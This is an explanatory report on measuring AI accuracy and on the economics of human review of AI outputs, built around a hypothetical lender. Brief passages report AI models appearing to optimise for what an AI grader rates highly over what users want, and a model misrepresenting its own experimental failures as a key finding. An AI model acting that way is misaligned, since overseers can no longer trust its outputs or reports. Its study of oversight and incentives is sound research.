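A model can have a high hallucination rate and still be well calibrated. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers only when it is 95% confident. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 760 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 200, so its hallucination rate is 40 out of 240, or 17%. A later version knows more and reaches 95% confidence on 980 questions. It gets 931 right, gets 49 wrong and declines 20, so its rate is 49 out of 69, or 71%. The two versions are equally well calibrated and equally cautious, but the later one has a higher rate because it declines far fewer questions.

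To measure calibration, the lender has to record the chatbot's confidence in each answer, group the answers by confidence, and count how many in each group are right. Suppose the chatbot gives 200 answers at 90% confidence and 150 are right. Its accuracy in that group is 75%, so it is overconfident. If the lender lets it give those answers without human review, 50 customers will get a wrong answer, rather than the 20 expected at 90% accuracy.

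Models have improved both at recalling facts and at declining to answer when they don't know. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. In its later results, the best accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The best figures are now 79% and 4%, though they belong to different models. The gain in accuracy is probably larger than it looks, because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

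Any such score depends on which questions are asked. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, built a test of 827 questions in Arabic. For much of it, they tried candidate questions on several LLMs and kept those most likely to produce false answers. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a model that fails 30% of such questions will not necessarily fail 30% of the questions customers ask. The lender has to estimate q from its own summaries and its own customers' questions.

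### Tests that supply the documents

A test of an LLM's memory is a poor guide to the accuracy of the lender's loan summaries, because the LLM writes them from the applicant's accounts. It is a better guide to the accuracy of the chatbot, because the chatbot may rely on memory when a search returns nothing useful. In Do Rosario and colleagues' comparison, retrieval eliminated nearly all the wrong answers the LLM gave from memory.

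Errors can return when models work with long documents. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tested more than 30 models on invented business documents such as leases. Roig generated the documents from a database of names, dates and rents, so the database held the correct answer to every question. Some questions could be answered from one document, others required adding up figures across several, and others concerned facts that did not exist.

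The best models answered more than 80% of questions correctly on documents totaling 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words. They did much worse on longer collections, of up to 200,000 tokens. In some cases, several models had rates of made-up answers above 70%. Questions that spanned several documents were much harder than questions about one, and models that were good at finding real facts still sometimes invented facts that were missing from the documents.

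Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, tested models from 2025, so current ones can probably handle longer files. The lender should still test its LLM on files as long as its real ones. Three years of accounts and bank statements could easily exceed 32,000 tokens, and testing on a three-page sample would not reveal the problem.

Current models still struggle to get everything right in a long professional document. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on GDP.pdf, which uses 100 PDFs with 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. GPT-6 Astra did so on 33.2% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 26.2%. A model can fail a task despite meeting most of its criteria, so these scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual criteria. If each PDF has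 one task, a task has about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass about a third of tasks. For people who rely on the whole answer, the share of tasks passed is still the more relevant score.

Models seem to invent less when they analyse data. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, gave models databases of hospital records, activity-tracker data and company accounts, and let them decide what to investigate. The researchers looked for cases where a model queried the data poorly but still reported something correct, which it must have remembered from training. Such cases were extremely rare. This evidence is reassuring for a lender but limited, because it covers true statements that the data did not support and does not show how often models made false ones.

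### Right on average and right every time

In AA-Omniscience, a model answers each question only once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the score cannot show whether the model would give the same answer again. Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how consistently they answer.

Two models can each be right 97% of the time but differ in consistency. One may always fail the same 3% of questions and answer the rest correctly every time. The other may have a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, so it would answer only about 86% of questions correctly five times in a row (0.97⁵).

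The two kinds of error need different tests. If the lender's chatbot always misstates the early-repayment fee, one test question will reveal the error, and the lender can fix the answer for everyone. If it misstates the fee to about 3% of the customers who ask, a single test question will probably miss the error. Asking the question many times, in different words, would expose it.

### True statements and poor decisions

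A model can give poor advice even when everything it says is accurate. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes a case about Anna, a homeowner who moved out of her flat in August 2024. She wants to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains.

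It did not mention that the requirement has a deadline. Anna must have lived in the flat for at least two of the five years before the sale, so she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. If a January sale fell through and the next buyer took until September, she could lose the tax break. She had asked only about the two dates because she did not know to ask about a deadline.

The lender's summaries can fail in the same way. Suppose the haulage company's turnover rose by 12%. One summary might report this correctly but omit that most of the growth came from one contract, which ends in March. Another might mention the contract only in its last line, after four paragraphs about growth. A third might give the correct profit margin, 4%, but not the usual margin for hauliers, so an officer new to the industry could not tell whether 4% is good. Claim-level verification would pass all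 three because it tests only the statements they contain.

A model can also answer the literal question but miss its purpose. An officer who asks for the company's strengths may be preparing for a credit committee that will ask about its weaknesses. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. Mowshowitz adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one reviewer's judgement, but if it is right, a lender that relies on an LLM to grade its summaries could end up giving high marks to unhelpful ones.

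Researchers can measure omissions if they first list what a good report should contain. Liu and colleagues did this with a checklist of 2,058 facts that a model could infer from their databases. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, included only about 48% of them, and GPT-5.2 included about 37%. The models had no instructions about what to look for, which made the task hard, and both now have successors.

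Some of the omissions happened while writing the final report. On company accounts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's working notes supported about 78% of the checklist, but its final reports supported only 61%, apparently because it left out many of the facts it had found. GPT-5.1's final reports, however, covered more of the checklist than its notes did.

Newer models can omit more than older ones. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one of Artificial Analysis' coding tests because it left out key facts more often.

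The lender could write its own checklist of items such as large customers, pending lawsuits and loans that fall due soon, and have software check that each summary covers them. This would catch the missing contract, but not a risk that nobody had thought to list.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tests models on its staff's own tasks, where omissions, emphasis and purpose all affect the grade. In its October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders used the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

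Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. These models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

An AI model can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct figure. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who checked the 22% against the experiment's records would have found it accurate.

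In November, Epoch repeated its tests with six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own draft may not fix these faults.

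A model that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that a person still has to find and fix each mistake, and that the models may have earned their marks on the easier criteria. However, the tests cover a few tasks at one demanding organisation, and other tests rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first across 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design. A lender cannot safely choose a model from either ranking without first testing it on the lender's own loan files.

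### Whether people judge better

People also omit facts and misjudge evidence, so when a model falls short of a high standard, a person might have fallen short too. The government attorneys in Afane and colleagues' study missed many legal provisions that an AI tool found. Experts make mistakes even when writing the answers for a test. Epoch's audit of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, corrected errors in 42% of them, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary on a news aggregator. Epoch's work tests set the standard it expects of employees, but they do not measure how often employees meet it.

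The Remote Labor Index makes a more direct comparison. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects when the test began, and on 16.1% eight months later. The 240 projects include architecture, animation and 3D design, so they are only loosely comparable to a credit officer's work.

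Models are getting better at judgement as well as facts, though not steadily. In Epoch's tests, the average score of Anthropic's best model rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, though the two rounds may not be comparable. Epoch has also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

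Better judgement will not make up for information that the model never receives. If the lender has already lent too much to haulage companies, neither an LLM nor a loan officer who sees only the applicant's file can take this into account. The lender could give the LLM its list of outstanding loans, but it is harder to supply what an officer learned by visiting the company's yard and seeing half the lorries idle.

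## When checking an output is worth its cost

Checking a loan summary against the accounts takes an officer's time, but a missed error harms the lender later. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models this trade-off by counting everything in minutes, including the harm from a missed error. In the model, a more accurate AI saves reviewers time over a wide range without reducing the number of errors that reach users.

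### The value of another minute

Suppose a draft contains an error that matters with probability q, and never more than one. If there is an error, the officer needs κ minutes on average to find it and R minutes to repair it, after which the draft is sound. An error she misses costs c minutes later, often to someone else. She knows q and decides in advance to check for t minutes. Her chance of finding an error in that time is

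1 − e^(−t/κ).

If κ is 5, she finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each further five minutes catches the same share of whatever remains, so the gains shrink. The expected total cost of a draft is her checking time, plus repairs, plus the harm from errors she misses:

t + q(1 − e^(−t/κ))R + q·e^(−t/κ)·c.

To minimise this, she can compare the cost of one more minute with its benefit. After t minutes, the chance that the draft had an error and she has not found it is q·e^(−t/κ). Further checking finds such an error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each find saves c − R minutes. Continuing is therefore worthwhile as long as q·e^(−t/κ) is greater than

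q† = κ/(c − R).

If q is already below this threshold, even the first minute costs more than it saves. If q is above it, she should check until the remaining chance has fallen to q†, which takes

t = κ ln(q/q†).

Suppose that at the lender κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours of staff time to fix. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate q | Best checking time per draft | Checking time per 1,000 drafts | Escaped errors per 1,000 | Total cost per draft |
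|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 206 hours | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 148 hours | 8.5 | 14.4 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 14 hours | 8.5 | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | none | 5 | 3.0 minutes |

When q falls from 10% to 1%, the lender saves about 190 hours a month, but the same number of errors escape, because the officer starts with a better draft and stops checking sooner, at the same remaining risk. The number of escaped errors falls only once q is below 0.85%. Below that level nobody checks the drafts, so every error escapes, but the drafts contain fewer errors to begin with.

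In this example, the officer's catch rate falls from 92% to 15%, although she is exactly as attentive as before. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, though attention may well decline too. The check is also worth very little at 1%, since skipping it would raise the total time per draft by only about four seconds, from 5.9 minutes to 6.0.

The lender could estimate κ by planting errors in old summaries. If officers who spend eight minutes on each one find 80% of the planted errors, κ is about 5. The cost c is harder to estimate and varies much more. If the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a branch, c might be 20 minutes, which makes q† 50%, so hardly any such answer would be worth checking. People say they already adjust for this to some extent. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 38% of participants said they always verify LLM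 output, 51% said selectively and 11% said never. A quarter said they decide based on the likely consequences of an error. These are self-reports, and people may check less than they say.

The officer may also care about only part of c. If she bears 60 of the 600 minutes, her own threshold is 5/50, or 10%, so at an error rate of 10% she has no reason to check. Then 100 errors per 1,000 outputs escape instead of 8.5, so how firms pay reviewers matters. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this kind of conflict with a similar model, in which a worker decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to verify the result. It finds that even a fully rational worker may check less than the employer would like, and that a better AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer because they delegate too much.

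### Making checks cheaper

Lowering κ can both save time and reduce escaped errors. Suppose the lender's software shows the relevant line of the accounts beside each figure, and this halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The threshold then falls to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and escaped errors drop from 8.5 per 1,000 to 4.2.

If q is below about 1.7%, halving κ makes the officer spend more time checking, because more checks become worthwhile. When q is 1%, she should spend 2.1 minutes instead of 0.8. Escaped errors still halve, and the total cost still falls.

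A tool can make people faster without lowering κ. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an LLM's explanation. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate.

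| Help provided | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| LLM's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 2% |

The paragraphs seem to have made errors easier to find, but they also made people more suspicious of correct answers. The explanations mostly persuaded people to accept the answers they were given, perhaps partly because the researchers had told the LLM to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A more neutral explanation might do less harm. The paragraphs may also work less well for complicated answers. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over the group with paragraphs could have been chance.

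Better evidence helps only if people use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that compares individual claims in an LLM's answer with claims and evidence from the source documents. In a test, 26 researchers trusted the LLM less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated display kept them from using the interface properly. κ also includes the time people spend waiting for a checking tool and learning how it works.

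### How review limits the time saved

If a person reviews every output, review time limits how much an AI can speed up the work. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster than the experts, and its work beat the expert's 39% of the time.

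An expert could review one attempt by the model and redo the task from scratch whenever the attempt does not beat the expert's own work. This would take about 360 minutes on average, with 4.5 for the model, 109 for the review and 246 for the redone work (61% of the 404 minutes the task takes without AI). The expert would then work only 1.12 times as fast as without AI, or 1.39 times as fast if the model made repeated attempts before the expert took over. With the older GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than working alone.

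Assuming that every failed attempt must be redone from scratch is pessimistic, since many need only small corrections. At the other extreme, Lijo assumes that corrections take no time, which gives a speedup of 404/113.5, or about 3.6 times. Even a perfect model that answered instantly could not raise the speedup above 3.7 times unless the review took less time.

Newer models are much closer to that ceiling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the experts on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. If an expert accepted all of those attempts and the other times stayed the same, the speedup would be about 2.3 times. The 84.9% includes ties, unlike the 39% for GPT-5, so part of the increase comes from the change in measure.

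According to Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026), most employees in a survey by the software company Workday said that AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but nearly 40% of the saved time went on rewriting, fact-checking and correcting errors. On those figures, AI still saves time overall, but the survey could not count errors that nobody had noticed.

### Overestimating the AI

An officer who overestimates the AI will check too little. Suppose q is 10%, but after a good month she believes it is 1%. She spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3, and 85 errors per 1,000 escape instead of 8.5. The lender's timesheets show a saving of about 205 hours a month, including repairs she no longer makes. But the extra escaped errors cause a loss of about 763 hours. Overall, the lender loses 558 hours even though it appears more efficient.

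In general, if she believes the error rate is m times lower than it really is, and still does some checking, the loss per draft is

κ(m − 1 − ln m).

With κ at 5 and m at 10, that is 33.5 minutes. The opposite mistake, believing q is still 10% when it has fallen to 1%, loses her only 7 minutes, because catching more errors partly offsets the time she wastes on good drafts. A lender that is unsure how accurate its AI is is therefore safer guessing too low.

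Lijo re-analyses an earlier experiment with consultants. The researchers picked a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% were right. Those who had GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct (the 11.5 minutes saved divided by the 24.5-point rise in wrong answers). The published data are consistent with the consultants over-trusting GPT-4, but also with their checking little because a mistake in an experiment has few consequences for them.

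### Earning the right to stop checking

If q is below q†, the lender should stop checking, but it can find out q only by checking. A short run of clean drafts is weak evidence that q is below q†. If the true error rate were exactly 0.85%, 100 drafts in a row would be clean 43% of the time. If q equals q†, the chance of k clean drafts in a row is (1 − q†)^k, which first falls to 5% at 352 drafts, so the lender needs about that many consecutive clean audits to say with 95% confidence that q is below the threshold. The number of audits needed is approximately 3/q†.

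Each audit has to be thorough, because a quick check can miss the errors it is meant to count. Under the model, finding 99% of errors takes 23 minutes a draft, or 135 hours for all 352. The audited drafts must also resemble the ones that will later go unchecked. Error-free summaries of hauliers' accounts are little evidence that summaries of restaurants' accounts will be accurate, and a new version of the LLM probably requires a new audit.

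An AI that is accurate enough to pass will often fail the audit. If its true error rate is 0.5%, well below the threshold, the chance of 352 clean drafts in a row is only 17%. At 0.1%, it is 70%. The lender can plan a larger audit that allows an error or two, but that takes more time. Higher stakes also mean auditing more drafts. If the loss from an escaped error is 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold falls to 0.083%, and the lender needs about 3,600 clean drafts, more than three months of its output.

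### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model by having one AI check another's work. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them, such as one from an earlier quarter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed each brief, using a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under the reviewer's instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Checking every figure took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%.

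With accurate information about the error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was abrupt. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters of the reviews included no lookups. The reviewer checked every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all reviews at 10% and above. In only 4% of reviews did the reviewer check some lines but not all, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

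Lijo then set the true error rate at 30% but told the reviewer it was 3%. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Using the stated time values for lookups and errors, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but missed errors added 135 minutes. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

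The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. At these stakes, about 67 clean audits would have justified skipping the review. In a separate comparison, a Haiku draft followed by a Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as a brief written by Sonnet alone, took 3.2 times as long and was no more accurate.

The experiment tested a single reviewing model, not people. The model's instructions stated the costs, and following such instructions differs from forming a judgement during a working day. The experiment also could not test whether the errors that escape review stay constant as accuracy improves, because nine lookups always found the planted error.

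In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) did test people, though only ten students, who inspected circuit boards with different defect rates and costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans, which was the best policy under the researchers' economic model. But when they were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected when they stopped. People may inspect in whole passes and adjust less finely to error rates than Lijo's formula assumes.

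### Where the model fails

Lijo took the theory of search from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who developed it for the US Navy. Koopman (1957) published a method for dividing a limited search effort that had first appeared in a confidential navy report. The underlying formula assumes that a searcher is about as likely to find the target in one minute as in the next, which suits a lookout scanning the sea for a ship. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called this assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but saw "definite drawbacks" in others, and extended the theory to other relationships between search effort and the chance of detection.

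The assumption may fail when an officer reads a summary line by line. Suppose she can check every line in ten minutes, so that an error still takes five minutes to find on average. Each minute is now as productive as the last until she reaches the end, so she should read either everything or nothing. The break-even error rate is 10/590, or 1.7%. At an error rate of 2%, she reads everything and catches every error, but at 1.5% she reads nothing and misses 15 errors per 1,000 summaries. A slightly more accurate AI therefore leaves more errors in the final summaries, although the total cost falls. In Huang and colleagues' model, a small change in the AI or the worker can similarly switch the worker abruptly from careful checking to none.

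The constant rate of escaped errors is therefore the least robust of Lijo's results. If the officer sends a draft for repair as soon as she finds an error, instead of checking for a fixed time, the rate varies only slightly, from 0.60% when q is 30% to 0.84% when q is 2%. With other detection curves, it can vary more. The result on over-trust is more robust because, with any detection curve, a reviewer who overestimates the AI never spends longer on the work or lets fewer errors through.

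Assuming at most one error per draft is unrealistic for long documents. If the 10% of summaries that are flawed contain three errors each, and each error causes a separate loss of 600 minutes, the best checking time rises from 12.3 minutes to about 17.8. Finding one error should also make the officer suspect others, but a checking time fixed in advance doesn't account for this.

Rare, very large losses can make checking worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose a minute of staff time costs £1, and one escaped error in 200 leads to a bad loan that loses £200,000, while the others cost £600 each. The average cost is then about £1,600, and q† falls from 0.85% to 0.32%. At an error rate of 0.5%, the lender should spend about 2.3 minutes on each draft instead of none. The lender could easily underestimate the average cost, because a year of records might contain no such loss. Even a correct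 average treats one loss of £200,000 as no worse than 200 losses of £1,000, though a small lender might not survive the single large loss. *GDPval* acknowledges that its estimates of time saved leave out catastrophic mistakes.

### When the number of cases grows

Better AI can also increase the number of outputs, so a lower error rate may not mean fewer errors. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, an agency's applications triple while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half. A surge nearly this large occurred in December 2025, when the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting.

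If the lender goes from 1,000 summaries with an error rate of 10% to 3,000 with a rate of 5%, the number of flawed drafts rises from 100 to 150. The number of errors that escape checking can rise faster. If officers spend the best amount of time checking each summary in both cases, the rate of escaped errors stays at 0.85%, so their number triples from about 8 to 25 a month. Total checking time more than doubles, from 206 hours to 444.

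If the lender has only the original 206 hours, each draft gets 4.1 minutes. Officers then catch 56% of the errors and miss the other 66. Evidence from patent offices suggests that people let more errors through when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

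A lender with more escaped errors is not necessarily worse off, because it may also be making three times as many good loans. A customer cares mainly about the chance of an error in their own case. The total number of escaped errors matters more when each one can do severe or irreversible harm, and to anyone who has to deal with them afterwards.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the volume of work keeps growing. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore favours limiting how many cases each applicant can submit. Its argument concerns institutions such as courts and patent offices, which anyone can approach. A lender can turn applications away more freely, but it has less control over how many questions customers ask its chatbot.

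## Why people check less carefully as errors become rare

A credit officer who loses nothing when she misses an error in an AI's summary has little reason to look for one. The lender could pay her for accurate summaries, but as the AI improves, she would earn nearly as much without reading them, because nearly all would be accurate anyway. Pay also can't solve the whole problem, because an officer who tries to read carefully may still overlook a kind of error she hasn't seen for weeks.

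### Paying for correct outputs

Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer k in time and effort and catches a share d of errors. The firm pays her a reward w for each output that turns out to be correct. If she approves an output unread, it is correct with probability 1 − q. If she checks it, the probability rises to 1 − q(1 − d), because an error survives only if she misses it. Checking therefore raises her chance of the reward by qd, and is worth her while only if

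w ≥ k/(qd).

In the table, k is $2 and d is 0.9. The last column shows how much an escaped error must cost the firm before paying the reward is better than having no check.

| Error rate q | Smallest reward per correct output | Cost of an error that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 | about $240 |
| 1% | $222 | about $25,000 |
| 0.1% | $2,222 | about $2.5 million |

The firm pays the reward on almost every output, including the great majority that were already correct before review. Suppose q is 1% and an escaped error costs $10,000. A check prevents $90 of harm on average and takes $2 of effort, but getting the reviewer to do it costs the firm about $222.

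Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they find that a firm may rationally respond by delaying a better AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. They also recommend AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose the overall error rate, q, is 1%, but all the errors fall in one recognisable tenth of the outputs. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so the firm needs to pay only $22 for each output in it. This averages about $2.20 per output across all outputs, instead of $222.

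Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove two more general results in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The first is that when pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output, keeping a reviewer's effort above a given minimum requires an expected payment of at least C/q, where C depends on that minimum. Random spot checks do not reduce this payment, because a firm that inspects one output in ten and pays only for those must make each reward ten times as large.

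The second theorem covers any rule under which more correct outputs never reduce pay, such as a bonus for reaching a target or for agreeing with other reviewers. For a reviewer who values every dollar equally, the expected payment must be at least C log(1/q), with a different constant C. This bound also grows without limit as q approaches zero, but far more slowly than the first. When q falls from 10% to 0.1%, the first bound rises a hundredfold and the second only threefold.

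The second theorem is also less discouraging than it sounds, because its proof requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate, while a real firm can change the rule as its AI improves. Suppose q is 1% and the firm pays a bonus only if a whole batch of 100 outputs is free of errors. The reviewer has about a 90% chance of earning the bonus if she checks everything and a 37% chance if she checks nothing, so a bonus of about $371 makes checking worthwhile. The average cost is about $3.40 per output. If q falls to 0.1%, the firm can use batches of 1,000 at nearly the same cost per output.

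To award the bonus, the firm must learn whether every output in the batch was right, which requires a second check at least as good as the one it is paying for. A careful reviewer would also lose the bonus about one time in ten through bad luck. Fines would be cheaper still for the firm, but both theorems rule them out by assuming that pay cannot be negative. At an error rate of 1%, a fine of $222 per missed error gives the same incentive as the reward, but a single miss would cost the reviewer more than the effort of a hundred checks is worth.

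Some firms may give up on careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who can either be careful and always succeed, or be quick and sometimes fail. The worker will choose to be careful only if the pay for success is at least the extra cost of being careful divided by the failure rate of quick work. If careful work costs the worker $5, quick work costs $3 and quick work fails 10% of the time, the minimum pay is $20. If AI lowers the two costs to $4 and $1, the minimum rises to $30, even though both kinds of work have become easier. Fahn and colleagues conclude that firms may replace well-paid, careful jobs with low-paid, low-effort ones, even where careful work creates more value.

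### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that firms use "sentinel tasks", a small random share of outputs with planted errors, and pay reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. Unlike real errors, planted errors do not become rarer as the AI improves. Because reviewers don't know which outputs contain them, they have to check every output to earn the bonuses, and they find real errors along the way.

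If the firm plants errors in a share s of outputs, a check earns the reviewer sd times the bonus on average, so the bonus must be at least k/(sd). If k is $2, d is 0.9 and s is 5%, the minimum bonus is about $44. In 1,000 outputs, she corrects about 45 of the 50 planted errors and earns about $2,000, or $2 per output, which just covers her effort. The error rate q does not appear in the formula, so the firm pays the same whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

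Planting fewer errors does not reduce the total the firm pays in bonuses. If it plants errors in 1% of outputs, the bonus must be $222, and the average is still $2 per output. A reviewer who dislikes uncertain income would probably want more. The firm must also pay someone to create the errors and keep track of them.

The evidence for this scheme is so far mathematical. Yin and colleagues simulated reviewers who labelled survey and protein data and responded to bonuses as the theory assumes. Their full method, which also chooses which items to send for review, cost roughly 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. Real reviewers might respond differently, and might resent the scheme if it feels like a trap.

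A reviewer who can recognise planted errors will concentrate on those. Suppose she can spot 40 of the 50 at a glance, perhaps because the altered figures are absurdly large. The other 960 outputs contain only 10 planted errors, so she has about a 1% chance of finding one in each output she checks. To keep her checking, the bonus must rise from $44 to about $213. She also collects the bonus on the 40 obvious errors, so the average cost rises from $2 to more than $10 per output. If she recognises all 50, no bonus will make her check the rest, because they contain no planted errors.

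Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that someone has since corrected, because these look like any other mistake. A firm with a very accurate AI may have few of them. Invented errors are easier to produce in quantity, but they have to resemble the AI's own. At the lender, changing a turnover figure is much easier than planting a convincing omission. Officers whose bonuses depend on finding wrong figures might learn to check figures and stop asking what a summary leaves out.

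The bonus also has to depend on the officer correcting the error. If the lender paid officers just for flagging summaries, they could flag every one and collect every bonus without reading anything. Yin and colleagues pay only when the reviewer's final answer is right.

The most serious danger of planting errors is that one reaches a real decision. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain one real error and 50 planted ones. An officer who catches 90% of errors misses about five planted ones and, on average, 0.1 real ones. If the software failed to restore the original summaries, the test would cause about fifty times as many missed errors as the AI. The software should therefore restore the original automatically, whether or not the officer caught the error, before anyone can forward the summary. Planting errors in copies of old, settled applications would be safer, as long as officers do not recognise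 the borrowers.

### When the AI is usually right

Bainbridge and *Flow-by-Flow* both warn that a reviewer with a financial incentive to look for errors can still miss a rare one. Such misses add to the effect of shorter checks, which make economic sense when q is low.

Some missed errors result from reasonable judgement rather than boredom. Suppose 60% of flawed summaries contain a vague sentence about debts, and so do 5% of sound ones. If 10% of all summaries are flawed, a summary with such a sentence has a 57% chance of being flawed. If only 1% are flawed, the chance falls to 11%. A loan officer who queries a summary only when she thinks it is probably wrong will query the sentence in the first case and ignore it in the second, although she notices it both times. The lender could tell officers to query anything with even a 5% chance of being wrong, since a query takes minutes and a missed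 error can take hours to fix.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated suggestion over other evidence. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis that the software proposes, or miss a tumour because the software did not mark it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, reports experiments in which people read scans far less accurately in both situations. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in how AI works. Sánchez treats these findings as early signals because each rests on a single study or a limited design.

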